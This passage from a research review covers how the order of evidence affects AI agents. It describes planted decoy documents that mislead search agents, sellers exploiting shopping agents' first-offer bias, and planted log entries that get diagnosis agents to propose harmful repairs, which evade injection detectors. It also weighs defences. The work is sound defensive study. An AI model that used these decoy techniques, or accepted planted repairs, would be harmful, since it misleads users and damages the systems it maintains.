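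The researchers took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, wrote a neighbouring question for each, and added ten documents answering the neighbouring question to the material the agent could search. These documents were ranked against ordinary results for a place in the top ten. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and the drop was statistically significant in six of them. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model built for this kind of work, had the largest drop, 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0%.

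Accuracy rose in one combination, from 43.0% to 52.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. Neighbouring answers can be useful clues. For a question about the hero of a video game, the planted document named the game, which helped Gemini find the hero. A true document can also mislead an agent without supplying its final answer. When Tongyi DeepResearch was asked for a chemical's database number, it found a planted molecular weight of 325.8. It correctly identified the figure as a weight, but then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the wrong compound's number.

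Which documents the agents opened also seems to have mattered here. On one benchmark, planted snippets appeared in all 100 runs that the researchers examined for each model. Tongyi DeepResearch opened at least one planted document in 74 of those runs, and Gemini did so in two. Tongyi gave the planted answer 27.0% of the time on that benchmark, compared with 7.7% for Gemini.

When people checked 40 of the planted answers, they found that none answered the original question and could confirm only 34 as correct for the neighbouring one. Some of the damage may therefore have come from ordinary errors in the documents, though this hardly affects the finding that agents gave the answer to the wrong question.

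As a defence, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the original question fixed and state exactly what each piece of evidence supports before using it. The share of answers that matched the planted one fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, and accuracy without planted documents stayed the same. But accuracy with planted documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so many of the agents that avoided the planted answer presumably gave another wrong one.

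### Why early and late evidence can both have the advantage

Zhang and colleagues also varied when Tongyi DeepResearch saw a planted document, always placing it at the top of the results page. The agent gave the planted answer 9% of the time when the document appeared early in the search, 10% in the middle and 15% late. With 100 questions per condition, the six-answer difference between early and late could be due to chance. But Zhu and colleagues found a much larger difference in the same direction. Agents endorsed the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they received the planted material before starting, 44.2% when it arrived during the research and 85.5% when it arrived just before they wrote the report.

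These results seem to contradict the experiments in which the first document had the advantage, but "first" and "last" mean different things in each:

| Experiment | What changed | Placed first or early | Placed last or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Yu | Rank of two documents on one page | 7.6 to 66 points more wrong answers | baseline |
| Zhu and colleagues, rank | Rank on results pages | 66.2% | 64.5% |
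| Zhang and colleagues | Turn in the search, always at the top of the page | 9% | 15% |
| Zhu and colleagues, timing | Stage of the research | 40.5% | 85.5% |
| Zang and colleagues (planning agents) | Round, with equal feedback afterwards | 43.5% | 29.9% |

A document's rank on a results page mainly affects whether the agent opens it, so rank matters most when the agent opens only a few documents. A document read early in the search can influence more of the later work, because it can shape the agent's notes and next queries. One read just before the agent answers can't steer the research, but it may stand out because it is recent, and the agent has no further research in which to check it.

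In an ordinary search, the later a document appears, the closer it is to the answer. If an agent takes ten turns, a misleading document seen on turn 2 can influence the next eight, but the agent can also use those turns to find the mistake. A document seen on turn 9 leaves only one turn for either. When Zang and colleagues held the chance of correction equal in their planning experiment, early content had the advantage. Late material had the advantage in the tests by Zhang and Zhu and their colleagues, probably at least in part because it left less time for correction.

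The best position for a decoy would depend on whether the agent reads selectively, how much its early findings guide its later searches, and whether it checks its answer at the end. No experiment has yet varied these three factors separately, and the existing experiments used different agents and tasks, so an attacker would find no general rule that the decoy should come first.

### How early documents steer later searches

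*FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how early documents influence what an agent looks for next. The main test agent, GPT Researcher, runs an initial search, uses the results to divide the question into smaller ones, and searches for each of those. If the initial search returns planted documents, the agent may add a question about the attacker's topic. For example, an agent studying commercial nuclear fusion might investigate a fringe method that the planted documents promote. That search is more likely to return further planted documents.

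The damage could come from this altered plan or from the number of planted documents the agent reads later. To separate the two, Pan and colleagues saved the lists of smaller questions from runs with one and with five planted documents, then reran the research, pairing each list with each number of planted documents. The table shows how much of the final report matched the planted claims. The score gives more weight to claims that shape a reader's overall view than to isolated facts, and the researchers chose those weights themselves.

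| Source of the question list | One planted document during the research | Five planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| Run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Adding four more planted documents made no difference with the less affected list, while changing the list alone added 8.7 points. The documents the agent read before planning therefore seem to have mattered more than the number of planted documents available afterwards. The two lists came from runs with different numbers of planted documents, so this isn't quite an order-swap test.

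The proposed defence repeats the user's original question whenever the agent chooses new questions to investigate. On ten questions, this lowered the score from 38.5% to 18.3% and improved the quality rating of the reports. But the planted documents remain in the search results, and those that closely match the original question can still mislead the agent.

Links can guide an agent in a similar way. Ye and colleagues kept a planted result in fifth place out of ten and compared a single page with an entry page that linked to several supporting pages. Agents followed the links, and they recommended a fictional product more often with the linked pages than with the single page. But part of this advantage came from the design of the test, because the search tool supplied more of the planted pages if an agent searched for the product by name.

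### Documents written to persuade a reasoning model

Other attacks from 2026 mainly target the acceptance test. In *AdversarialCoT*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question that argued for a false answer in a style resembling the target model's own reasoning. A second model revised the document after seeing how the target responded. The attack succeeded on 52% to 80% of questions, depending on the model and question set, compared with 21% to 47% without the revisions.

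Documents tailored to one model usually worked less well on another. The attacker also needed to see the target's reasoning and the documents it had retrieved. The targets retrieved documents only once, so the results don't show how an agent that can search again would respond, which Song and colleagues leave to future work.

Apparent agreement between sources can also persuade models. Chen and colleagues tested 13 models and found that commands hidden in a page succeeded only 0.3% of the time on average. A single page that imitated an authoritative institution succeeded 14.2% of the time, three apparently independent pages 24.8%, and three pages that cited one another 37.2%. Across all the attacks, the success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

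During research, a model may accept a document that it would reject if asked to check it. Zhu and colleagues planted only documents that five models, each with access to a search engine, had unanimously judged misleading. The research agents ran on three of those same models, yet they still endorsed many of the false conclusions. Telling the agents to verify evidence as they worked, or having another agent check the finished report claim by claim, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

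## Shopping agents that accept the first offer

The research agents in the previous section chose among documents that were already available. A shopping agent may have to wait for offers, because some sellers reply faster than others. If it accepts the first suitable offer, it buys without seeing the slower sellers' prices.

### A simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market, built mainly at Microsoft Research, in which language models act for both customers and businesses. A purchase goes like this:

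1. The customer's agent searches and gets a list of businesses, each with a name and a short description.
2. It sends messages to some of them, for example to ask about prices or parking.
3. The businesses' agents reply with messages or with order proposals, which list items, quantities and prices.
4. The customer's agent fetches its new messages and pays for the proposal it wants. It can do this as soon as it has one proposal.

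The businesses are Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The benefit of a purchase to the customer is

utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If they cost $15 on average, the value is $30, so a suitable meal gives a utility of 18 at $12 and 12 at $18. A $10 meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating gives −10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases.

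### List order and arrival order

Bansal and colleagues tested how two kinds of order affect agents' choices. In the first test, a search returned three identical businesses, and only their positions in the list changed. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the last of the three in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches.

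The second test looked at the order in which proposals arrived, and here every model that managed to buy anything strongly favoured the first. The web summary of Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* gives these shares:

| Model | Accepted first proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
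| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.0% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

The paper's weakest preference for the first offer was GPT-4.1's in the contractor market, where it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

All these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each row is probably based on about 15 purchases. That is enough to show a strong preference, because an agent choosing at random among three proposals would have only about a 0.03% chance of picking the first at least 12 times out of 15. But the sample is too small to show that one model in the table is more biased than another. If the list test was equally small, it could have missed a moderate preference for one position.

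### Whether taking the first offer cost anything

Bansal and colleagues say that the businesses in the list test were identical, but they don't say whether the competing proposals were. If the proposals were identical, accepting the first one saved time without leaving the customer worse off. If they differed, the shares don't show how often a better proposal came later. Gagan Bansal's talk on *Magentic Marketplace* sums up the result as "Speed beats quality", but the test shows only that agents favored earlier proposals, not that they passed up better ones.

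It is also unclear why the agents chose the first proposal. An agent might pay before the other two arrive, or it might read all three and prefer the earliest. Bansal and colleagues favour the first explanation and call the behaviour satisficing. The remedy depends on which is right, because making an agent wait helps only if it then compares the offers.

One way to measure the cost would be to raise the price of the first proposal until the agent stops accepting it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, used this method on sales phrases such as "Only a few left in stock." They showed models two matched products, added a phrase to one of them, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. In six of the conditions, models chose the product with the phrase in at least 95% of trials when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to cancel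 this preference ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Similarly, a model that always accepts the first of several equal proposals might switch if that proposal cost 2% more, or only if it cost 20% more. An agent that pays before the other proposals arrive might accept any price it considers reasonable.

### Longer lists and worse purchases

The closest evidence of harm comes from an experiment on the number of search results. In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, Bansal and colleagues raised the number from 3 to 100. Consumer welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft's charts give approximate levels, on a scale where the best possible result is about 2,200:

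| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Messages per customer with 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 |
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | over 110 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 |

(Microsoft's text gives 1,400 for GPT-5 with the longer list, but the chart's figure fits the 44% drop better.)

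Bansal and colleagues suggest that first-proposal bias contributes to these losses. An agent that sees more results may contact more unsuitable businesses, so the earliest proposals are more likely to be poor, and the agent accepts them anyway. Under the utility formula, paying for an unsuitable order is a pure loss.

The differences between models fit this explanation only partly. GPT-4o accepted the first proposal every time in the table above, yet it lost the least welfare. Sonnet 4 lost the most while contacting few businesses. According to Microsoft, it often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted, so much of its loss may come from choosing badly whom to ask. (The proposal test used the newer Sonnet 4.5, which may behave differently.)

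First-proposal bias may also do little harm when every candidate is suitable. When agents received the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible welfare.

The experiment therefore shows that a longer list can leave customers worse off, but not how much of the loss comes from the order of proposals. A follow-up test could keep the businesses and their proposals fixed, change only how quickly each business replies, and compare welfare. The simulator's code is public, so this test should be feasible.

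### Speed as an attack

Suppose two restaurants meet all of a customer's requirements, but one charges $12 and replies in ten seconds, while the other charges $18 and replies in one second. An agent that accepts the first suitable offer spends $6 more than it needed to.

This meets all three conditions for the plain form of an order attack. The expensive restaurant replies quickly, so its offer arrives first. The offer passes the acceptance test because it is suitable, and the agent stops before comparing prices. The restaurant does this without lying, planting instructions or hiding anything. It also doesn't need to know which model the agent uses, since every model that completed purchases in the test favoured early proposals.

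Defences against deception wouldn't catch this bias towards the first offer. Bansal and colleagues also had businesses use fake credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and injected commands. Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these, yet it accepted the first proposal 93.3% of the time.

A market operator can't simply ban fast replies, because customers often benefit from them. But Bansal and colleagues warn that if speed decides most sales, businesses gain more from replying faster than from improving their offers. Honest sellers would then have to compete on speed too.

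### Collecting offers before showing them

The operator could instead remove the advantage of replying first. In the simulated market, agents fetch their messages from a central server, so the server could hold all proposals for a fixed period and then deliver them together. Suppose four suitable offers arrive at these times:

| Arrival | Price |
|---|---|
| 1 second | $18 |
| 8 seconds | $14 |
| 20 seconds | $12 |
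| 40 seconds | $11 |

An agent that accepts the first offer pays $18. If it instead collects offers for 30 seconds, it receives three at once and can choose the one at $12. It still misses the $11 offer. A 60-second window would include that offer but make every customer wait longer. Within the window, a seller gains nothing by replying after one second rather than 20.

Bansal and colleagues didn't test such a window. It would let an agent compare offers, but the agent might still not do so. The offers would also have to appear in some order, so a preference for certain list positions could replace the preference for early arrivals.

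### Order within a list

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, found much larger list effects than Bansal and colleagues did. They showed models a mock shop page with eight products placed at random in two rows of four. They also randomized prices, ratings and labels, which let them estimate how much each mattered.

In their statistical model, moving a product from the bottom row to the top adds r to its score, and multiplying its price by m subtracts s × ln m. The two effects cancel when

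m = e^(r/s)

Their estimates of r and s give these values:

| Model | r | s | Price multiple that cancels the top-row advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.224 | 1.623 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.045 | 1.612 | 1.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.344 | 2.190 | 1.17 |

For Sonnet 4, a $20 product in the bottom row would be as attractive as the same product at about $43 in the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini the third and fourth.

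GPT-4.1 showed almost no preference for list position in the simulated market, perhaps because its task there was different. It first saw only names and descriptions, and could ask businesses for details before buying. On the shop page, it had to choose directly from eight products. The small size of the earlier test may also explain part of the difference in results.

Telling the models to ignore position did little to weaken these preferences, which also persisted when the models received a plain text list instead of a picture of the page. The preferences can also change without warning. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. In a later poster on the same project, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues add GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and again report that position effects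 differ between models.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 hotel-booking tasks based on real New York hotels and repeated each task with the options swapped. Five small or older models chose the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The hotels differed in price and quality, so whoever controls the list's order could sell such an agent a worse room for more money. The other 23 models, including GPT-5.4, passed Kireyev's test for responding to more than position. But the test allowed a model to choose the first option up to 85% of the time, and one model that passed chose it 80.7% of the time.

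Reporting only the average result of a swap test can hide this problem. A model that always takes the first option will choose each product half the time across the two orders, which looks like indifference. Buecheler and colleagues warn about this and left Llama 3.1 8B out of their comparisons between models because position drove its choices. The same model is one of the five that Kireyev found choosing by position.

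### What else an operator could change

An operator that collects offers could shuffle them before delivery. This would be fairer to sellers, but an agent that always takes the first offer would then choose at random. Sorting suitable offers from cheapest to most expensive would help that agent more, but it might hurt an agent like Qwen3-4B, which favoured the last position.

The market could also compare offers by a fixed rule. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies a market in which AI agents bid to answer a user's prompt and the highest bidder wins. Except in ties, the order in which bids arrive doesn't affect who wins. Bidders may still behave strategically, which can reduce the market's efficiency by up to about 37%, though the losses in simulations were often much smaller. Applying this rule to restaurants would require a reliable way to check that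 each offer meets the customer's requirements.

When agents bargain, the operator could let the buyer name a price first. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found in experiments that higher opening prices from the seller generally led to higher final prices, and that buyers paid less on average when they made the first offer. Collecting sellers' offers wouldn't remove this effect, because each offer would still be a starting point for bargaining.

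All of these remedies rely on the operator wanting buyers to choose well, but an operator may earn more by selling the best positions. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates platforms and sellers that exploit the biases of shopping agents. It assumes that a top position can add 1.30 to a product's score, while differences in quality and price account for only about 0.15. The simulation can therefore show what might happen if position mattered that much, but it is not evidence that position has such a large effect.

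## Incident-diagnosis agents and planted explanations

An agent that looks for the cause of a software fault may get it wrong if it accepts the first explanation that fits. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which describes a diagnosis system for heavy-vehicle software, notes that agents tend to do this. Some of these agents also carry out repairs, so someone who plants a false explanation may get them to damage the system they maintain.

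### From alert to repair

Large websites usually consist of many small programs, called services, that send requests to one another. They constantly record what they are doing, and engineers call these records telemetry. There are three main kinds:

- Metrics are numbers over time, such as memory use or errors per minute.
- Logs are lines of text about single events, such as a failed login.
- Traces show the path that one request took through the services.

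Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, divide the agent's work into three stages. An alert starts the agent, for example when the number of errors passes a limit. The agent then queries the telemetry over several rounds. Once confident, it submits a root cause and a repair to an engineer or to another agent that carries out the repair. In an ordinary run from the 2025 version of the paper, the alert reported many "page not found" errors. The agent listed the running services, read the web server's logs and the traces, and checked the firewall. It then blamed a wrong setting that kept one service from connecting to a port.

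Diagnosis is difficult partly because the service that reports errors often isn't the one at fault. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online shop in which a fault cut off the inventory service. The shopping cart could no longer reach it and filled its logs with errors, while the inventory service reported none because it had stopped receiving calls. An agent called FoA matched the incident to a fixed procedure that doesn't include reading logs, and blamed the cart in its first round. An agent that wrote its own database queries found the refused connections, checked that requests to the inventory service had stopped, and gave the right answer.

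### How often agents err without an attacker

Bi and colleagues tested 90 such cases from eight public datasets. Three simple set-ups that leave the reasoning to the model got the cause right on their first answer in 65% to 77% of cases, averaged over mid-tier models from 2026. Five published agents that follow more prescribed procedures scored 16% to 53%. The best single run used GPT-6.1 Sol with the coding tool Codex and reached 88.9%.

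In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found a similar range in 5,000 runs on a train-booking system. Nine agents running on Qwen 3.5 Plus were right 42.6% to 79.6% of the time, and one reached 90.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The OpenRCA agent, which commits to an answer as soon as it can produce one, was among the weaker designs at 46.6%.

The researchers also studied failed runs by one of the better agents. It kept an early hypothesis despite later evidence against it in 28.0% of those runs with Sonnet and 34.6% with Qwen. More often, it misread what some of the telemetry meant (86.0% with Sonnet and 61.5% with Qwen). Failed runs also took more rounds on average than successful ones (38.2 against 30.5 with Sonnet), which suggests that stopping too soon wasn't the main problem.

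Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested six older open models in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* and found that fixing on one hypothesis too early was among the clearest predictors of a wrong answer. Runs that did this were right at least 15 percentage points less often than runs that didn't. The link may not be causal, since a difficult case might produce both the fixation and the error. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) describes a related failure, in which agents don't redirect their search after evidence weakens their first line of inquiry.

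Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, found that one instruction caused many of their diagnosis agent's timing errors. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, received 30 minutes of telemetry from the OpenRCA benchmark and had to work out which component failed, why and when. The instruction was to prefer the candidate whose abnormal readings began earliest, because causes come before effects. With it, 53% of the start times the agent gave fell on the edge of the 30-minute window, where no fault in the benchmark could have begun. Deleting the instruction reduced the share to 15% and raised the number of fully correct answers from 11 to 19 out of 78. They ran the changed version only once, but when they repeated the original version, the result changed in only one case.

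They suspect that the first readings in a window were often left over from the previous fault. The rule was based on when events happened, not when the agent read about them, so the mistake came from a poor heuristic rather than early stopping. The benchmark's own agent came closer to showing an order effect. In the runs Gopal and Krishnan observed, it often did not examine all the files and tended to pick the first anomaly it detected.

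### Why outsiders can influence logs

Applications commonly log part of what the user sent, such as the username in a failed login, so that engineers can find out why a request failed. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a provider should record such details faithfully, but that doing so puts text written by strangers into every program that later reads the log. If that program is a language model, the log becomes an untrusted source, like the web pages that research agents read. Outsiders have less influence over metrics, which are mostly numbers, but they can still set off an alert by causing enough errors.

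### An attack that needs little knowledge

The attacker whom Pasquini and colleagues studied can only use the public site and learn what any outsider could, such as which web server it runs. The attacker doesn't know which model or agent the target uses, which user inputs the target records, or whether an engineer reviews the repairs. The planted text pairs a plausible cause of the errors with a harmful repair.

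The researchers used AIOpsLab, a test suite with realistic applications. They tested every combination of three applications, two agents, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs, running each of the 36 combinations five times. ReAct, the simpler agent, alternates between reasoning and acting, while Flash also supervises its own workflow and takes past failures into account. An attack succeeded if the agent proposed the attacker's repair within 35 rounds, as judged by a separate language model. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts and found no mistakes.

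The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials:

| What varied | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Return to a vulnerable software version 93%, install from an untrusted source 88%, weaken a security setting 88% |

The application made the biggest difference to the attack's success. In the hotel system, outsiders could plant text only in the web addresses recorded in traces, where it became garbled. The online shop produced much more telemetry that outsiders couldn't influence, so the agent was less likely to come across a planted entry.

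GPT-4.1 resisted more often than the older GPT-4o, probably because it was better at detecting that the planted entries looked out of place, but Flash with GPT-4.1 still accepted the attacker's repair in 82.2% of trials. In a separate test on real faults with no attacker, the same combination succeeded in only 18 of 36 runs. The tasks differed, but an agent doesn't have to work out a planted explanation itself. Both models are now old, and newer ones may resist better.

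The attack also worked when the agent checked for problems on a schedule rather than in response to an alert. Flash with GPT-4.1 proposed the attacker's repair in 11 of 15 such trials.

Ordinary injected instructions failed completely. The researchers added a harmful repair to each of ten standard phrases for hijacking a language model, then delivered them in the same way to the combination that had been easiest to attack. They tried each phrase three times with the model's external safeguards switched off. The agent recognised the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs, ignored it in 42.9%, and ran out of rounds in the rest. Hidden commands also had almost no success against web research agents, as an earlier section described, but an agent that rejects injected commands may still accept a planted explanation.

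This also makes the attack hard to filter out. Two commercial-grade detectors of injected instructions, from Microsoft and Meta, caught none of the planted explanations, and a third, DataSentinel, caught 15%. The agents sometimes added details that made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one run, the agent looked up the web server's exact version and included it in its report, which could make an engineer more likely to approve the repair.

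### Whether the planted explanation came first

Pasquini and colleagues list the steps of one successful attack, on the social network with Flash and GPT-4o:

| Step | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fetched the metrics |
| 2 | Read the number of network transmission errors |
| 3 | Read the number of dropped packets |
| 4 | Read memory use |
| 5 | Read the web server's logs, which contained the planted text |
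| 6 | Fetched the traces |

The agent then submitted the attacker's explanation and repair. It had spent four steps on other evidence before it reached the planted text, but the metrics could only show symptoms. The planted text was the first complete explanation it found, with both a cause and a remedy.

This run clearly meets the second of the three conditions for an order attack given in the opening section, because the decoy passed the agent's acceptance test. It probably also meets the third, since the agent made only one more query after reading the decoy, although it had up to 35 rounds, and the published steps don't show it weighing a rival explanation. It doesn't meet the first, because the attacker made the agent likely to read the planted text at some point but didn't move that text ahead of a competing explanation.

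There were hardly any other explanations to move the planted one ahead of. The researchers ran the applications without any fault, so the errors came from the attacker's own requests. The agent had to infer from the pattern of errors that an outsider was sending bad requests, whereas the false explanation was written out in the logs. The agent made that inference in about half of the runs with ordinary injected instructions.

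Early stopping describes some runs better than others. In the trials without an alert, the agent took an average of 12 to 21 rounds, depending on the application, and still usually proposed the attacker's repair.

### An experiment that would isolate order

An order-swap test would need a real fault, so that the agent has a true explanation to find. It could work like this:

1. Introduce a fault and make sure that one log entry identifies its cause and repair as fully as the planted entry does for the false one.
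2. In half of the runs, arrange for the agent to receive the planted entry first and the true one later. Reverse them in the other half, and change nothing else.
3. Run each order several times, let the agent stop whenever it likes, and count the harmful repairs.

If the two orders give different results, a second version of the test could make the agent read both entries before it answers. If the gap then disappears, early stopping caused it, but if it remains, the first explanation probably affects how the agent interprets the second, as the agents' own notes did in the planning experiments described earlier. Most of the material for the test exists, since AIOpsLab includes more than forty fault scenarios and Pasquini and colleagues have released their code.

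### Removing what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes the decoy before the agent can read it. During set-up, the defender sends test requests containing a unique marker and finds every place where the marker appears in the telemetry. A language model then helps write a template for each of these entries, showing which parts came from the user. When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces those parts with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same input always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell when one user caused fifty errors. Engineers keep access to the original records.

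With AIOpsShield, none of the repeated attacks succeeded. To test whether the defence also hindered normal diagnosis, the researchers ran Flash with GPT-4.1 on 12 tasks, three times each. Flash succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

But this test could have missed some harm. The agent failed five of the 12 tasks every time even without the defence, so those tasks couldn't show a drop in performance. The 12 tasks covered only two types of fault, a wrong port setting and an unregistered database user, and diagnosing them doesn't seem to require reading what users typed. If a service crashed only when a name contained an unusual character, a defence that hid the name might keep the agent from finding the cause.

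AIOpsShield also protects only the entries that its templates cover. The set-up might miss a route into the logs, or an entry might have too little structure for a template to match. Pasquini and colleagues recommend checking the templates by hand, and argue that defenders have the advantage because they can inspect their own source code. The defence can't stop an attacker who tampers with the agent's tools or other sources of information. It also doesn't change how the agent reasons, so an agent that accepts the first complete explanation will still accept one that comes from elsewhere.

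Other researchers have tried to improve those habits. Lu and colleagues built DiagGuard, which gives the agent an overview of the available data before its first query and makes it reconcile its answer with the evidence before submitting. This raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 configurations they tested. They didn't test it against planted text, which would be part of the evidence the agent has to reconcile. The system in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* has several language models investigate separately, using different methods, and ranks an explanation higher when they agree. That should help when one of them settles on a poor explanation too early. But if they all read the same planted log entry, their agreement could make the false explanation look better supported.

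## Randomised and breadth-first search as defences

Removing an attacker's text, as AIOpsShield does with logs, only works in places where the defender knows the text can enter. Another defence leaves the decoys in place and changes the order in which the reasoner reaches them. The order can be random, so the attacker can't predict it, or it can follow a fixed rule such as breadth-first search, which has no heuristic to manipulate.

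### Inputs that slow an algorithm down

Programmers faced the problem of predictable order long before language-model agents existed. Quicksort, a common way to sort a list, picks one item (the pivot), compares all the others with it, and puts the smaller ones on one side and the larger ones on the other. It then does the same to each side. With seven items and a pivot that always falls in the middle, this takes 6 comparisons for the first split and 2 for each remaining group of three, or 10 in total. If the pivot is always the smallest item left, each round removes only the pivot, and the total is 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21. Sorting n items takes about n²/2 comparisons with the worst pivots and about n log₂ n with the best.

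McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, described a program that forces bad pivots on almost any quicksort. Many sorting routines never look at the items themselves, but ask a separate function which of two items is larger. McIlroy's program replaces that function and makes up the values as the sort proceeds:

1. At the start, no item has a value.
2. When the sort compares two items without values, the program gives one of them a value higher than any it has given so far. It prefers the item that looks like the pivot.
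3. An item with a value always counts as smaller than an item without one.

The pivot therefore gets its value early in each round and turns out to be smaller than nearly everything still unsorted. Choosing pivots at random doesn't help, because the program decides the pivot's value after the sort has picked it. This makes it an adaptive attacker. OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, a test file from an operating system, lists the damage for 4,096 items:

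| Sorting method | Comparisons under attack |
|---|---|
| Quicksort with random pivots | 8,388,649 |
| Bentley and McIlroy's quicksort | 1,645,585 |
| Introsort | 151,580 |
| Heapsort | 48,233 |

Quicksort with random pivots would need about 56,500 comparisons on average for any list the attacker fixed in advance. The adaptive attack makes it about 150 times slower.

An attacker can reuse the list that McIlroy's program generates. If a quicksort chooses pivots by a fixed rule, the list will slow down any copy of it just as much. Against random pivots, the saved list is useless unless the attacker knows the seed. A mailing-list post, *Worst-case performance of quickSort / getPivot*, notes that a list built against one seed causes the same slowdown whenever the sort starts from that seed again. The post also explains that introsort does so well without any secret because it begins as quicksort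 but switches to a method with a guaranteed limit on its running time if the splitting goes too deep.

Crosby and Wallach attacked hash tables, which use a hash function to assign each item to a bucket. If the items spread out evenly, finding one takes a step or two, but if they all land in the same bucket, the program has to search them one by one. For *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2003), they used about an hour of computing time to find text strings that land in the same bucket in the programming language Perl. Loading 90,000 of these strings took one version of Perl 6,506 seconds, while a version with a different hash function took under two.

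Their main remedy, universal hashing, picks the hash function at random from a large family. Any two items that the attacker chose beforehand are then unlikely to collide, even if the attacker has the program's source code. The protection depends on keeping a random key secret, because an attacker who learns the key can compute collisions. Universal hashing is also somewhat slower. In one benchmark, a universal hash function processed 33 megabytes per second, while the simplest ordinary one processed 50.

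One program they examined, a cache of internet addresses, relies on a stopping rule instead. After following 100 entries in a bucket, it stops and acts as if the item weren't there. This does little harm in a cache, which only has to look up the address again. But a reasoner that assumes something doesn't exist because it hasn't found it yet may draw a false conclusion.

These attacks slowed sorts and lookups but did not make them return wrong answers. Delays can still do harm when work keeps arriving. Crosby and Wallach sent carefully chosen traffic to a network monitor called Bro at less than dial-up modem speed, and Bro failed to examine 71% of what it received.

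### How often a random order puts a decoy first

For a reasoner that stops at the first hypothesis to pass its acceptance test, time isn't the only thing at stake. Suppose it examines hypotheses in a uniformly random order, and that k decoys and m correct hypotheses would pass. The hypotheses that would fail don't matter, because they never end the search. Each of the other k + m is equally likely to come first, so

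probability of accepting a decoy = k / (k + m)

With one decoy and one correct hypothesis, the reasoner is wrong half the time, and with nine decoys it is wrong 90% of the time. The attacker can therefore succeed more often by planting more decoys, without predicting the order, and planting nine web pages may cost little more than planting one.

Randomising the search order also loses the benefits of the heuristic. In the five-hypothesis example from the opening section, the reasoner that stopped at 0.80 was always right when nobody interfered. With a random order, it is wrong half the time, whether or not there is an attacker.

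Comparing a few hypotheses helps somewhat. If the reasoner tests two of the five at random and takes the better one, it finds the truth 40% of the time and accepts the decoy 30% of the time. In the remaining 30%, neither passes, and it has to keep looking or report that it has no answer.

A defender can also change k and m. A stricter test that catches six of nine decoys lowers the error from 90% to 75%. Finding eight more correct hypotheses instead would lower it to 50%. The reasoner could also draw a source at random, then a document from that source. Nine decoys on one website would then count as one, although the attacker could respond by spreading them across nine websites.

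If no decoy can pass, k is zero and the probability of accepting one is also zero. This holds for a sound theorem prover with true premises, and random order is most clearly useful in this case.

### Voting over several runs

A reasoner can also run the whole search several times and take the majority answer. If a single run is wrong with probability p, three independent runs produce a wrong majority with probability

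p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers three wrong runs, and the second covers two wrong runs and one right one. The table combines this with the previous formula:

| Decoys (k) | Correct hypotheses (m) | One run wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
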